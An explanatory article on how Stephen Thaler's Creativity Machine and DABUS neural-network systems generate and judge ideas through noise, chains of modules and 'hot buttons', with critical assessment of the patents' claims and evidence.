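# DABUS: how Stephen Thaler's neural network system works, and its "unified sentience" patent

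## The Creativity Machine, Thaler's earlier system

DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience") is an AI system designed by Stephen Thaler, an American physicist, at Imagination Engines, his company in St. Charles, Missouri. It consists of many small neural nets that link into chains, each of which represents an idea. Thaler received a US patent on it in 2019. When Imagination Engines announced the patent, it credited DABUS with inventing an emergency beacon and a container with a fractal surface, and presented the design as a way for machines to generate the equivalent of subjective feelings. The company's *The Recent Leap from Conscious to Sentient Machines* (2021) called DABUS "arguably sentient". Thaler also went to court in several countries to have DABUS recognised as an inventor. The Economist's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* recounts that campaign.

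DABUS grew out of a simpler system, the Creativity Machine, which Thaler had been developing since around 1990. The earlier system already used the same basic method of disturbing a trained neural network and then picking out the good results.

### Neural nets and what damage does to them

A neural net is a program built from simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a connection weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A pattern written as numbers, such as the notes of a tune, goes in at one end, and another pattern comes out at the other. To set the weights, a training program gives the net an example, compares its output with the correct output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the net gives good answers, and what it has learned is stored in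 its weights.

Thaler wanted to know what would happen if he damaged those weights. One Christmas Eve he trained a net on the words of Christmas carols, then ran a second program that cut its connections one after another. According to *The Machine That Invents* (Hesman, 2004), a profile in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, the net at first produced intact carols. As the damage spread, it produced new lines pieced together from old ones, such as "All men go to good earth in one eternal silent night". Hesman dates this to 1989, while Imagination Engines' *IEI History* gives 1988 and a slightly different line. The company's version adds that the net had no meaningful input during the process. Other researchers in the same period were damaging nets to imitate dyslexia, but Thaler was interested in what a net produces from its stored memories and the damage alone.

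His next step was to disturb the connections a little instead of cutting them.

### Generator, noise and critic

*Device for the autonomous generation of useful information* (Thaler 1997, US patent 5,659,666) describes a machine with two nets that builds on this observation. One is the generator, called the "imagination engine" in the patent, though Thaler later preferred "imagitron". It is trained in the ordinary way on examples from some field, such as songs or cars. A program then adds noise by randomly changing the generator's weights, inputs or neurons. With a little noise, the generator still produces things it learned, but as the noise increases it starts to blend them. In Thaler's example, a net trained on pictures of animals produces ordinary cows and birds at first, then something part cow and part bird.

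The other net, the critic, scores each of these outputs. The system saves outputs that score above a threshold to a file or uses them directly, and discards the rest. A feedback connection from the critic to the generator allows the scores to change the noise. According to Imagination Engines' summary of the design, the critic can raise the noise when more novelty is needed, or lower it so that the generator can learn the better ideas.

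The Creativity Machine scores the output of a trained generator rather than random numbers because the training keeps the candidates sensible. In the patent's car example, the generator learns to turn 29 performance characteristics into 29 design specifications, and the critic learns the reverse mapping. The program feeds random performance figures into the generator, which produces a car specification, and the critic predicts how such a car would perform. The program then compares this prediction with what the user asked for, such as at least 30 miles per gallon on the highway and a price of at most $25,000. Because the generator has learned how the specifications of real cars relate to each other, weight and tyre size stay roughly in proportion to horsepower even when noise disturbs its connections. After a set number of failed attempts (Thaler suggests ten), the program starts removing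 the generator's connection weights one at a time, and restores any whose removal throws the predicted performance too far off.

In the music example, the generator trained on phrases from twenty well-known songs, learning to continue each from its first three notes. The critic learned its standard from roughly 170 examples: twenty popular phrases with a score of 1, fifty random note sequences with a score of 0, and about a hundred machine-made melodies that a human panel had rated in between. Thaler then let the pair run until it had collected 11,000 phrases that the critic rated acceptable. He told Hesman that some of the songs were good and disparaged others.

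According to Imagination Engines' own history, a New Scientist cover story of the 1990s closed with an AI expert's objection that the Creativity Machine resembled a perpetual motion machine. The company answers that the machine runs on entropy, which is plentiful. This seems right as far as it goes, because noise does supply endless variations, but it provides no standard for telling good ones from bad. In the patent's worked examples, people set that standard by rating melodies, ranking the looks of coffee mugs or writing down what a car should do.

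The patent's first claim covers the combination of a trained neural network, a gradually increasing disturbance, a second network (the critic) trained to spot desirable outputs, and feedback from the second network to the first. Some of the other claims allow an ordinary program to serve as the critic.

### Memorising the good ideas

Both nets in the 1997 design were trained beforehand. The system archived good ideas, but the generator did not learn from them. Thaler (2008), in *Device for the autonomous bootstrapping of useful information*, US patent 7,454,388, acknowledges that the earlier architecture could not learn from its own successes and failures. In the newer design, the generator trains on any output that turns out well, which adds the idea to its memories. The critic also trains on that output, paired with how well it did. Later noise then acts on both new and old memories, so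 ideas can build on earlier ones.

"Memory" has a fairly exact meaning here. Many of these generators are auto-associative nets, which learn to reproduce whatever pattern they receive. Train one on a large number of faces and it will return a new face almost unchanged. Give it a picture of a foot and what comes back is badly off. The distance between the pattern that went in and the pattern that came out is the reconstruction error, and a low error means that the pattern is familiar. (DABUS relies on this number to link its nets into chains.)

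Thaler describes a police sketch program that works this way. The generator, trained on faces, produces variations, and a crime victim rates how much each resembles the attacker. The critic learns to predict the victim's ratings and can then screen faces much faster than a person could. The generator trains harder on faces that match more strongly, until the attacker's face dominates its memory. If no close match appears for a while, the critic raises the noise.

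The other main example is a six-legged robot whose two nets start out untrained. Noise in the generator produces a sequence of four leg positions, and a sonar unit measures how far the robot moved forward. If it moved far enough, the generator memorises the sequence while the critic learns how far it carried the robot. Thaler reports that the robot began to develop a forward gait after four minutes. This is better evidence of self-teaching than the songs are, because success was measured by distance rather than judged by a person, though Thaler still chose walking forward as the goal.

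The patent also covers the opposite operation, "detraining". To stop a net from storing a pattern, the program trains it on a deliberately corrupted version.

### How much noise

Everything depends on the dose. Thaler (2015), in *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience*, the published application for the DABUS patent, measures it as the mean disturbance per weight:

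⟨δw⟩ = (1/Nₛ) Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the trained value of a weight, wᵢ′ is its value while disturbed, and the sum runs over all Nₛ weights in the system. The disturbances are all positive and of equal size, so they can't cancel out. If a net has 1,000 weights and the program adds 0.2 to fifty of them, the mean disturbance is 0.01. In each round, called a perturbation cycle, the program disturbs some of the weights and then lets them return to their trained values before it picks new ones.

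A graph in the application shows what happens as ⟨δw⟩ goes up. The curve to watch is the rate at which the net puts out intact memories, which is the overall rate of patterns multiplied by the chance that any given pattern is an intact memory. It climbs to a peak at a critical level of disturbance and then falls. Thaler divides the graph into three regions:

- U, below the peak, where the output is mostly intact memories.
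- V, a narrow band just above the peak, where the net produces mildly false memories. These are close enough to what it learned to be plausible and different enough to be useful now and then.
- W, further up, where the output is nonsense.

The critic's job, then, is to keep the generator in V. The curve's peak determines where V begins. The curve has no such marker for where V ends, which depends on whether the patterns still look plausible to whoever is judging.

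### The rhythm of new ideas

Thaler also makes the odder claim that new patterns arrive more slowly and less regularly than remembered ones. He told the two apart using an undisturbed copy of the generator, which reproduces familiar patterns accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. He reports that as the noise rose from the peak into V, patterns appeared less often and at irregular intervals.

His measure for this is a fractal dimension, D₀, which expresses how densely a series of events fills a stretch of time. In its simplest form, for N₀ patterns in N perturbation cycles, it is

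D₀ = ln N₀ / ln N

If the net produces a pattern in every cycle, the figure is 1. Ten patterns in 100 cycles give 0.5, and ten in 1,000 cycles give 0.33. Thaler takes the lower figure as a sign that the net is producing something new.

Thaler's supporting evidence is another graph. He fixed the number of output patterns (N₀), recorded D₀ and the number of cycles the net needed to produce the patterns (N) over a number of trials, and found that D₀ increases as 1/ln N. But with N₀ constant, the numerator in the formula for D₀ is also constant, so D₀ must be proportional to 1/ln N whatever the net does. A series of coin flips would give the same straight line. If Thaler calculated D₀ from the formula, the graph only restates a definition. It would be a finding only if he measured D₀ separately, for example by checking how many time windows of various lengths contain a pattern. He treats N and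 D₀ as two measurements but gives no procedure for the second. For confirmation, he cites random walk theory and statistical mechanics, as set out in his 2014 paper "Synaptic Perturbation and Consciousness". A theoretical derivation can explain the relationship, but it can't replace an independent measurement of D₀.

The simple formula also ignores spacing. Ten patterns at even intervals and ten in a single burst both score 0.5 over 100 cycles, so the formula detects slow output but not irregular output. These problems don't refute the underlying observation, which one could test by checking whether slow stretches of output contain the patterns that the undisturbed copy fails to reproduce. Thaler says that slow, hesitant output is not a sufficient sign of novelty, so he also checks the patterns directly.

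### The toothbrush

The Creativity Machine's showpiece is a toothbrush design, which Imagination Engines dates to 1996. The company says the machine varied features such as the number, grouping, inclination and stiffness of the bristles, and arrived at a specification very different from its training examples. Hesman reports that two neural networks learned about toothbrush design and performance and produced a design with crossed bristles, which became the Oral-B CrossAction.

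The toothbrush project is poorly documented. The company's history lists it under August 1997, as the first contract of the newly incorporated firm, and doesn't name the client. Thaler had traded under another name since 1995, which may explain the discrepancy. Hesman's passage on the brush cites nobody at the manufacturer. These accounts also leave out what brushes the nets trained on, how the critic scored cleaning, and what the client's engineers did with the specification afterwards. The machine quite plausibly suggested crossed bristles, but how much it contributed to the finished product is unknown.

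Imagination Engines concedes that the problem was "already half solved", since people had been putting bristles on handles for centuries, and describes the machine's contribution as optimisation. Somebody had decided in advance which features could vary, including the grouping and inclination of the bristles. The machine could therefore arrive at crossed bristles, but not at a way of cleaning teeth without bristles.

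### The bottleneck

Thaler's stated reason for moving on from the Creativity Machine was practical. Its critic can check every output of a single modest generator, but Thaler wanted generators on the scale of the brain's cortex, with many nets running at once, and at that scale the arrangement no longer works. Nobody knows in advance which net to disturb to get a needed idea, so potentially all of them receive noise, and a promising pattern may appear anywhere among them.

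A program has to monitor the whole collection. Thaler argues that if this program takes turns with the generator on the same computer, it checks only intermittently and misses patterns that form in between. If it runs on a separate machine, each snapshot of the generator's state requires sending billions of bytes over an ordinary network link, and the evaluation of each pattern arrives late.

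## How DABUS forms ideas as chains of neural nets

DABUS divides the generator's work among many small nets, called modules, which start out unconnected. According to Thaler's *Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI* (2021), chains of modules first form in response to patterns from the environment, and random disturbances to the connections then produce alternative chains, which represent new concepts. Imagination Engines describes these chains as short-lived structures that fade as others replace them.

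The published patent application sets out several ways for modules to link. All of them depend on reconstruction error.

### Recognising a pattern

Most modules begin as auto-associative nets, which learn to reproduce their input. Thaler writes the reconstruction error as

δ = |P_in − P_out|

where P_in is the module's input, P_out is its output and the bars stand for straight-line distance. He also allows the root-mean-square difference, a kind of average over all the numbers in the pattern. Suppose a pattern consists of eight numbers between 0 and 1, and the module gets each of them wrong by 0.1. The straight-line distance is then 0.28 and the root-mean-square difference is 0.1. Only the root-mean-square version is sure to stay between 0 and 1, which is the range Thaler uses when he displays the errors on a screen.

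In one of his experiments, each module has eight input neurons, four middle neurons and eight output neurons. The net can't easily copy its input because eight numbers have to pass through four neurons. It learns to reproduce the patterns in its training set, but other patterns tend to come out distorted. If a module could copy any pattern, its error would always be low and couldn't be used to tell which patterns were familiar.

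### Following one chain

The application's musical example shows how a chain grows. It has 10,000 modules and 10,000 random four-note melodies, apparently one per module.

1. Noise disturbs one module, called the seed, and it puts out a four-note phrase. (An outside input can also start the process.)
2. The program broadcasts the phrase, which means that it feeds the phrase to the other modules and measures the error of each.
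3. The module with the closest memory has the lowest error. Its output, a variation on the phrase, becomes the second bar.
4. The program broadcasts the second bar, another module responds with a third, and so on.

This rule favours small steps, because a low error means the responding module has changed the phrase very little. Each bar therefore closely resembles the one before.

The application is inconsistent about which module responds. In one passage, the program keeps broadcasting until it finds a module with a low enough error. In another, the module with the lowest error in the collection responds. Stopping at the first adequate match is quicker, but the result depends on the order in which the program tries the modules. Finding the best match requires testing all of them, which means about 70,000 tests for a chain of eight modules in a collection of 10,000.

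Thaler reports that chains often close into loops, so that a melody returns to its opening theme. Loops are to be expected with a limited number of modules. If the best match always responds, and each module returns roughly the same phrase each time, then within 10,000 steps the chain must return to a module it has already visited and repeat from there.

Thaler explained the linking to The Economist using the example of wheels and axles, both of which are round. One net learns images of wheels and another learns images of axles. When the nets are shown an axle, both recognise it and they join into one structure. With enough nets, Thaler said, DABUS could learn to assemble a whole car and then generate ideas for new ones, though he said it had not invented any cars.

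Linking by similarity works better for a melody made of variations than for an invention, which usually combines things that don't resemble each other. Imagination Engines gives a hypothetical chain for the invention of the toothbrush: hog whiskers, embedded in, bamboo stalk. There is no reason to expect a module trained on bamboo to return a low error for a pattern that represents whiskers. To build a chain like this, DABUS needs modules that turn one pattern into a quite different one.

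### Bridges between different subjects

In DABUS, training can turn an auto-associative module into a hetero-associative one, which maps one pattern to a different pattern. For example, module D might emit a pattern that module E recognises while noise is disturbing E. E then outputs a pattern well removed from the one it received, and module F happens to recognise it. E trains with D's pattern as the input and its own disturbed output as the target. After enough training, D's pattern leads to F without any noise. E now serves as a bridge between D and F, and Thaler notes that it no longer expresses content of its own.

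A bridge made this way is accidental, because noise produced the association and nothing in the procedure so far checks whether D's subject and F's subject are related. Another version in the application has a better basis for its links, because they reflect things that occurred together. When several things appear together in the environment, the modules that recognise them become active together, and each trains to produce the memory of the next. One of those things can later call up the rest.

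Bridging also creates a problem for the recognition test. Once E has learned to turn D's pattern into a different one, it no longer reproduces D's pattern, so its reconstruction error for that pattern rises. Under the rule that formed the chain, E should then stop responding to D. Two other designs in the application avoid this problem.

In the simpler design, each module has two parts. An auto-associative part checks whether the incoming pattern is familiar. If it is, noise excites a hetero-associative part, which outputs a related pattern for broadcast.

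The other design uses one net for both recognition and association by inverting patterns, swapping every 1 for a 0 and every 0 for a 1. Suppose a module emits 10110010. The program first sends out the inverted version, 01001101. A module that has learned to return this inverted pattern unchanged has a low error and so passes the test. The program then feeds that module the original 10110010, which it has learned to turn into an associated pattern. Thaler proposes this design for building directed graphs, networks of concepts whose links run one way.

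### Strengthening a chain

The simplest way to strengthen a chain is to train its modules while patterns pass through it. Each module adjusts its memory towards the pattern it receives, so its error on that pattern falls and it responds more readily the next time. A low level of noise is then enough to set off the whole chain. Thaler compares this to wearing a path between the modules. The memories also grow more alike as they adapt to each other. With enough training they would presumably become identical, and the application gives no point at which to stop.

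DABUS can also store a numerical weight for the link between two modules. Thaler bases this on Hebbian learning, the principle that a connection should grow stronger when both ends are active at once. His example makes the change in the link between modules i and j proportional to

(1/2 − δᵢ)(1/2 − δⱼ)

An error below 0.5 thus counts as recognition and an error above 0.5 as failure. Three pairs of errors show what the product does:

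| δᵢ | δⱼ | Product | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.12 | Stronger: both modules recognise the pattern |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.12 | Weaker: only one recognises it |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.12 | Stronger: neither recognises it |

The last row is a problem because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so two modules that both fail to recognise a pattern get the same boost as two that both recognise it.

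In a large collection, such pairs would far outnumber the useful ones. If ten modules out of 10,000 recognise a pattern, they form 45 pairs, while the 9,990 that fail to recognise it form nearly 50 million. At least for random data, most of those failures would have a root-mean-square difference above 0.5. Two random eight-digit binary patterns differ in four places on average, which gives a difference of about 0.71.

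This is easy to fix by updating the links only between modules that respond, or by counting any negative factor as zero. The product itself contains no such condition, but Thaler probably intends something like it, since he offers the product only as an example and elsewhere speaks of "resonances" between modules.

The weights save work because the program can start with the modules that have the strongest links to the sender instead of broadcasting to every module. The monitor, the part of DABUS that Thaler calls the "thalamobot", can also save work if it contains a net that has learned which modules followed which in earlier chains. In the application's illustration, eight modules have linked, and this net proposes two more to complete the chain.

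Both shortcuts favour links that already exist, which makes old ideas more likely to recur. Thaler partly remedies this by feeding noise into the net that makes the proposals, so that it suggests alternative endings.

### Dissolving a chain

To break an unwanted chain, the program disrupts the recognition that links its modules. It trains one or more of them to answer the offending pattern with its inverse. A module that receives 10110010 then returns 01001101, with every bit wrong. Its error rises sharply, it stops responding, and the chain breaks at that point. Thaler calls such a module a "naughto-associative net". The method builds on the detraining in his 2008 patent.

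Breaking one chain can damage others, because the retrained module no longer responds to that pattern from any sender. Every other chain that relied on that response loses the link too.

In the application's other, cruder method, the program raises the noise while the chosen modules are training, so that they learn random patterns and lose what they had stored. Unlike inversion, which targets a particular pattern, this can erase everything a module has learned.

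### Why there is a screen and a camera

The monitor has to find promising chains among thousands of modules that are all active at once, so Thaler displays the modules' states on a screen and points a camera at it. The brightness at each module's place on the screen represents its reconstruction error or the activity of its neurons. The monitor runs on a separate computer and processes the camera's images at about 30 frames per second or more. This setup is why the granted patent, Thaler (2019), is titled *Electro-optical device and method for identifying and inducing topological states*.

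The Economist's reporter saw a set-up of this kind in St. Louis. It had four computer towers, an array of screens on which blocky red lines crept across a black background, and a camera filming the screens.

The figures in the application don't support Imagination Engines' claim that this arrangement is faster than a network cable. The company argues that millions of pixels carry information side by side, while a cable carries it in sequence. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 0.9 megabytes, so 30 frames per second come to about 28 megabytes per second. An ordinary gigabit network link can carry up to 125 megabytes per second. A camera also normally sends its own pictures to the computer through a cable.

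The saving in data comes from summarizing the generator's state, not from using a screen to send it. Thaler objected to cables because a full snapshot of the generator takes up billions of bytes. But if the screen shows one shade of grey per module, 10,000 modules need only 10,000 bytes per frame, which a cable could easily carry.

The optical arrangement is easier to justify when many computers run modules at the same time. One camera can view several screens at once, and in announcing the patent, the company emphasised that this preserves the simultaneity of ideas forming on different machines. The monitor also doesn't have to trace every possible connection between modules, because the active ones stand out in the picture.

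DABUS doesn't require a physical camera. The patent application also covers loudspeakers and microphones, a virtual camera that moves through a three-dimensional model of the modules, and versions in which the two parts exchange data within one computer or between computers.

### Picking out new chains

Most of what appears on the screen is routine activity. The monitor removes it with novelty filters, which are auto-associative nets like the modules. A novelty filter trains continuously on the picture, so it learns to reproduce what usually appears there but reproduces anything else poorly. The difference between the picture and the filter's version of it therefore shows mainly what is new. Thaler also allows a simpler method, which is to subtract each frame from the next.

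In one version, the monitor divides a 640 by 480 pixel image into 4,800 squares of 8 by 8 pixels. Each square has its own filter of roughly a thousand neurons.

Because each filter learns only what is normal in its own square, the filters could miss a new chain made entirely of modules that are often active, but never before in that combination. A filter that learned how modules usually connect across the whole display could catch such a chain. The application also describes a filter of this kind, but doesn't compare the two approaches.

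The monitor has other ways to search. It can look for slow, irregular output, which Thaler associates with novelty. This works because a chain tends to flicker at the same rhythm as the disturbed module that drives it. The monitor can also move a small attention window around the display. One net, disturbed by noise, keeps moving the window, and another checks what the window contains. When the second net finds something unusual, it reduces the noise in the first, so the window settles there.

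A single frame shows which modules are active but not the order in which they joined. The same modules in a different order may represent a different idea, so the monitor keeps a running list, called a buffer.

According to Imagination Engines, the novelty filters only pass new chains to later stages and send nothing back to the modules. The later stages evaluate the chains and can then change the noise or the learning.

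### Three levels of noise

Thaler describes three general ways to run DABUS:

- With no noise and no learning, data from the environment passes through the modules, and the monitor looks for unusual chains. This is closest to ordinary data mining.
- With a little noise, the modules produce several interpretations of a new input. The monitor steers them towards a consistent one and then triggers learning to fix it in memory.
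- With a lot of noise, DABUS largely ignores its input and recombines what it has stored. Thaler calls this "eyes shut" discovery, or dreaming.

The noise can also differ from one module to the next. If it stays low enough for every module in a chain to produce an intact memory, the chain can still be a discovery, because the combination of memories may be new. If the noise rises above that level in one module, that link in the chain is a false memory.

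Thaler also proposes running the whole system in cycles of high and low noise, to imitate how people get ideas when they aren't thinking about a problem. When noise is high in both the modules and the monitor, chains form that the monitor doesn't detect. These chains leave traces because the modules are training throughout. When the noise subsides, some of the chains become active again as memories, and the monitor can then examine them.

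### The demonstrations in the application

The application describes three set-ups with numbers, and Thaler calls only one of them an experiment. That experiment used 10,000 8-4-8 modules that had learned randomly generated bytes (strings of eight binary digits). He applied one byte to all the modules and displayed their errors as shades of grey from 0 to 255. A camera read the display, and the monitor translated the picture into an output pattern.

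This measured how strongly each module responded to a given byte and didn't involve any chains. Recognition was also easy, because there are only 256 possible bytes. If each module held one, every byte was stored about 39 times. Thaler says the system can learn to improve its translation from picture to output, but he doesn't report how often the output was correct, how accurately the camera read the greys, or how the speed compared with a cable's.

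The melody example does involve chains, and the only reported result is that they frequently loop back to the opening theme. Thaler doesn't report how many loops occurred or how many melodies a critic accepted. He also doesn't compare the chains with bars picked at random, the obvious way to test whether chaining improves the music. The stored melodies were random, so the modules held no information about what sounds good. Any musical quality had to come from the resemblance between successive bars or from the critic's selection.

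Thaler says he found the 4,800 novelty filters useful for isolating new chains, but he doesn't say what share of new chains they caught or how often they raised false alarms. His only measurement is a rough one of computing load, that the filters alone were enough to bog down most multi-core machines of the time.

These set-ups are also much smaller than those the company later claimed. The byte experiment had 10,000 modules of 20 neurons each, or 200,000 neurons in all. In its announcement of the patent, Imagination Engines says it has scaled the method to trillions of neurons, at least five million times as many, but does not say how many modules it used or what they had learned.

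## How "hot buttons" judge ideas, and how this differs from the Creativity Machine

DABUS judges an idea by the memories it triggers. The idea is a chain of linked modules, whose output can activate further modules. These form a second chain, which Thaler treats as the idea's predicted consequences. If the second chain reaches a hot button, a module that stands for a strongly good or bad outcome, the system changes the noise or the learning rate across all its modules. This change either preserves the idea or breaks it up.

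### From idea to verdict

A figure in the patent application shows an idea of four modules, U1 to U4, and a consequence chain of six, O1 to O6. Thaler describes the process roughly like this:

1. U1 to U4 link up and form the idea.
2. The idea activates O1, which activates O2, and so on. Thaler's term for this second chain is an "associative gestalt", and he compares it to an opinion about the idea.
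3. The chain reaches O6, the hot button, which belongs to a strong positive or negative association.
4. O6 sets off a specialised module, through which the monitor releases a "simulated neurotransmitter" into the whole system.

The neurotransmitter is only a change of settings. Thaler likens added noise to adrenaline and noradrenaline, and the signal to learn to serotonin and dopamine. Apper, a patent practitioner who filed the brief against Thaler in a US appeal, objects to this language in *The Folly of Artificial Intelligence as Inventor* (2021). Apper complains that Thaler said in a lecture, and meant literally, that hot buttons secrete neurotransmitters. The patent application, however, defines the release as a simulation that works by disturbing weights or neurons.

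After a reward, the monitor lowers the noise, so the modules in the chain produce steadier patterns. It also raises the learning rate, which is how far the weights move in each round of training, and the momentum, which is how much each weight change continues in the direction of the previous one. The modules train continuously, so they now learn their links faster and with less interference. This strengthens the consequence chain along with the idea, and DABUS stores the two together.

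After a penalty, the monitor raises the noise. A moderate rise makes the modules produce variations, which may link up into a better idea. A rise into region W, where the output is nonsense, breaks up the chain and can erase the memories of modules that are still training. The surviving modules can then link with others. The monitor may also contain a timer that steadily raises the noise as a search goes on, which Thaler compares to frustration.

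Thaler's accounts of penalties don't fully agree. In the application, a negative consequence chain may either strengthen or weaken an idea. Strengthening it could make sense, because a memory of something dangerous is worth keeping, but he doesn't say what determines which happens. In an interview for IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship*, he said that a chain grows stronger if it leads to a hot button and otherwise dissolves through random disturbances, which would mean that dull ideas disappear without any penalty.

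### Whiskers and bamboo

In a hypothetical example from Imagination Engines, the idea of a toothbrush is a chain linking "hog whiskers," "embedded in" and "bamboo stalk." The company adds a chain of consequences in which scraping the teeth removes food, which limits bacteria and so avoids tooth decay.

Avoiding tooth decay is clearly the hot button in this example, though the company doesn't label it as one. When the chain reaches it, the monitor lowers the noise and raises the learning rate, which strengthens all seven links. If the whiskers had instead joined with a poisonous twig, and that had led to scraped teeth and then sickness, the noise would have risen and the chain would have broken up. The whiskers could then have linked with bamboo.

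Most of the consequence chain is ordinary knowledge. A system that has often encountered food residue together with bacteria, and bacteria together with decay, could learn those links as bridges between modules. The hard step is the first one, from whiskers in a stalk to scraped teeth. Nobody has yet seen such an object, so no memory connects it with teeth, and the example doesn't explain why it leads there when it could just as easily lead to "sweep floor" or "scrub pot".

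DABUS also doesn't check whether the consequences it predicts are true, so a false prediction of something wonderful earns the same reward as a true one. Thaler accepts this, writing that the system will invent significance for its own activity, "valid or not". His walking robot, by contrast, learned from the distance it had actually covered.

### Several hot buttons at once

Imagination Engines compares DABUS to a high striker, the fairground machine where a hammer blow sends a puck up towards a bell. The bell represents a hot button, and a significant idea rings it. An idea with two important consequences can ring two bells, in which case the system releases proportionately more neurotransmitter and strengthens the idea further. If an idea leads to both a good and a bad outcome, the two releases cancel out and the idea fades.

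The neurotransmitter release reaches every module, which is a problem when many ideas form in parallel. In the company's example of a double reward, it strengthens every chain active at that moment, so an unrelated chain gets the same boost as the idea that triggered the reward. This might even out over many cycles, since an irrelevant chain should coincide with penalties as well as rewards. The application also allows more localised releases, which would help if the monitor could tell which modules to target.

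### What makes a module a hot button

Hot buttons determine which ideas survive, but the application is vague about where they come from. Thaler writes that in the brain, some modules are tied to the release of neurotransmitters from birth and others become tied to it through learning. For DABUS, he says only that the release happens when a hot button becomes active or when the monitor recognises a certain kind of consequence chain. He doesn't describe a procedure for turning an ordinary module into a hot button.

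In the 2021 paper on "vast topological learning", Thaler describes chains as growing stronger or weaker when they take in nets that hold "memories of impactful events or things". This identifies what a hot button contains, but not what makes an event impactful. A module represents a memory of toothache as a pattern of numbers, just as it does a memory of a doorknob. It can return a low reconstruction error for either, so something else has to mark toothache as bad.

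One version of the monitor contains a penalty detector and a reward detector, which are nets that translate the pattern of active modules into patterns representing past harms or benefits. They could learn which chains tend to end badly, but only from a record of what counted as harmful. A module could also become a hot button by repeatedly occurring together with an existing one, much as the sound of a drill becomes unpleasant to a dental patient. This doesn't explain where the first hot buttons come from.

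People are the most likely source of what DABUS treats as good. Thaler told IPWatchdog that DABUS has "no clearcut goals" and that nobody gave it prompts. But he also said that its training had exposed it to concepts and their consequences, and that people occasionally correct it as parents would correct a child. Whoever chooses those consequences or makes the corrections strongly influences these judgments.

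People also choose among the results. Thaler described a "witness" net that monitors the chains and memorises their shapes, so the most frequently recurring ideas come to dominate its memory. Users can then query it with keywords, pictures or sounds, and pick out ideas that serve a particular goal.

Apper goes further and argues that a human programmer sets all of DABUS's criteria. His evidence is a passage about "predetermined criteria" in the 1997 Creativity Machine patent. Apper treats the later patents as improvements built on the same core, but the passage doesn't show how DABUS gets its hot buttons. His complaint that Thaler hasn't disclosed the training data is stronger. Without that data, outsiders can't tell which outcomes DABUS learned to favour, or from whom. This also weakens a claim Apper quotes from Thaler's court filings, that the machine and not a person identified what was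 new and significant about its inventions. The final step may well have been automatic, but the source of the standard for significance remains unknown.

### The two systems side by side

Thaler and his company describe the differences between the two systems as follows:

| | Creativity Machine | DABUS |
|---|---|---|
| What represents an idea | A pattern of neuron activity | A chain of modules |
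| Connections between nets | Permanent | Form and dissolve as the system runs |
| Where judgement happens | In a critic attached to the generator | In consequence chains and hot buttons |
| What merit looks like | A number | The location and shape of a chain |

Thaler changed how the system represents ideas because he wanted to combine the output of many generators into ideas involving millions or even billions of neurons, according to Imagination Engines' *IEI's Scientific Mission*. A critic for patterns of that size would have needed an impractically large training set. In the abstract of a talk, IEEE's *The Non-protoplasmic Sentience Driving DABUS* (2023), Thaler adds that the older system did well in narrow fields but couldn't make discoveries that spanned several. With chains, each module has to cover only its own subject.

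This spreads the training across modules, but some module still has to learn that bacteria lead to decay. The modules also still use patterns of neuron activity, which they exchange to recognise each other.

The connections between DABUS's modules seem to be much more flexible than those of the Creativity Machine, where the designer decides which net feeds which. It is less clear how flexible they are in practice. According to Apper, Thaler said in his lecture that people have to connect the output of one DABUS net to the input of others. If so, at least part of the layout is manual.

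### Is merit a number or a shape?

Thaler wants merit to be a shape for a philosophical reason. Some people argue that numbers can't reproduce feelings, and he writes that DABUS therefore "partially relies upon non-numerical measures of merit". Older critics might rate an idea from 0 to 10, or measure how far it was from a target pattern. The DABUS monitor can instead detect a particular form, such as a ring of active modules with a given radius and position on the display. Thaler adds that a consequence chain conveys more than its hot buttons, because an idea that solves a problem may also call up other associations.

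The monitor can respond to what it detects only by changing the amounts of noise and learning. Thaler writes that it may increase learning "in proportion to the promise offered by said core idea", which requires a measure of how promising the idea is.

The company's rule for combining hot buttons also implies that consequence chains with completely different shapes could trigger the same release of neurotransmitter. The company gives no formula, but suppose that each reward counts as +1 and each penalty as −1. An idea with two rewards and one penalty then totals +1, the same as an idea with a single reward. An idea with one of each totals 0, the same as an idea that reaches no hot button.

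The chain's shape can also show why an idea was judged as it was. For example, a chain that runs from scraped teeth to less decay explains the verdict, provided that someone can read what each module stands for. If a critic gives a coffee mug 7 out of 10, the score doesn't show what is good about the mug.

### Do they differ in kind?

Imagination Engines says DABUS has no separate generator or critic, because the two have merged into one system. It says the closest thing to a critic is a sensor that detects when a chain takes in a hot button and then triggers the release. The company stresses that this sensor needn't be a neural net, but the Creativity Machine's critic didn't have to be one in 1997 either. Like a critic, the sensor also responds to good and bad ideas by adjusting the system that produced them.

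Imagination Engines' biography of Thaler, *Stephen L. Thaler, Ph.D*, says DABUS is not a generator combined with a net that tells real from fake, which is the design of a generative adversarial network. This doesn't distinguish DABUS from the Creativity Machine, whose critic wasn't limited to telling real from fake either. It could score melodies or predict the performance of cars.

The patent application presents DABUS as "an enhanced manner of operation of Creativity Machines". Of its four independent claims as filed, two require a critic that judges merit, and a further claim places that critic among the same modules that generate the ideas. Another independent claim replaces the critic with a "recognition system" that judges chains by features such as location and shape. That claim comes closest to the company's description, but its list of features also includes reconstruction error,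 which is a number. Thaler describes the critics in his 1997 and 2008 patents as controlling simulated neurotransmitters too, so even these aren't new to DABUS.

Other descriptions also present DABUS as a continuation of the Creativity Machine. The USPTO, the US patent office, noted in a 2020 decision that Thaler's petition called DABUS a "creativity machine". Oblon's *Creation vs. Conception*, a law firm article, quotes Thaler saying that DABUS includes "a first artificial neural network" made up of smaller ones, and "first" implies at least one more. When Imagination Engines announced the patent, it placed DABUS in a series of inventions that all use noise to drive brainstorming between two or more nets. These descriptions are weaker evidence than the overlap in what the two systems do, and they aren't conclusive, since inventors often present new work as an improvement on their old patents.

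Thaler's best reply is that concepts and consequences grow together in one structure that nobody laid out in advance. He writes that the consequence chain "carves" itself out of the mass of modules, just as the idea does. This is a real difference from the Creativity Machine, whose car critic also predicted consequences, but only the 29 performance figures that Thaler had chosen beforehand. DABUS could in principle connect hog whiskers to tooth decay without anyone having told it to check dental health. A module that forms part of an idea in one chain could also serve as a consequence in the next, so no net is permanently a generator or a critic.

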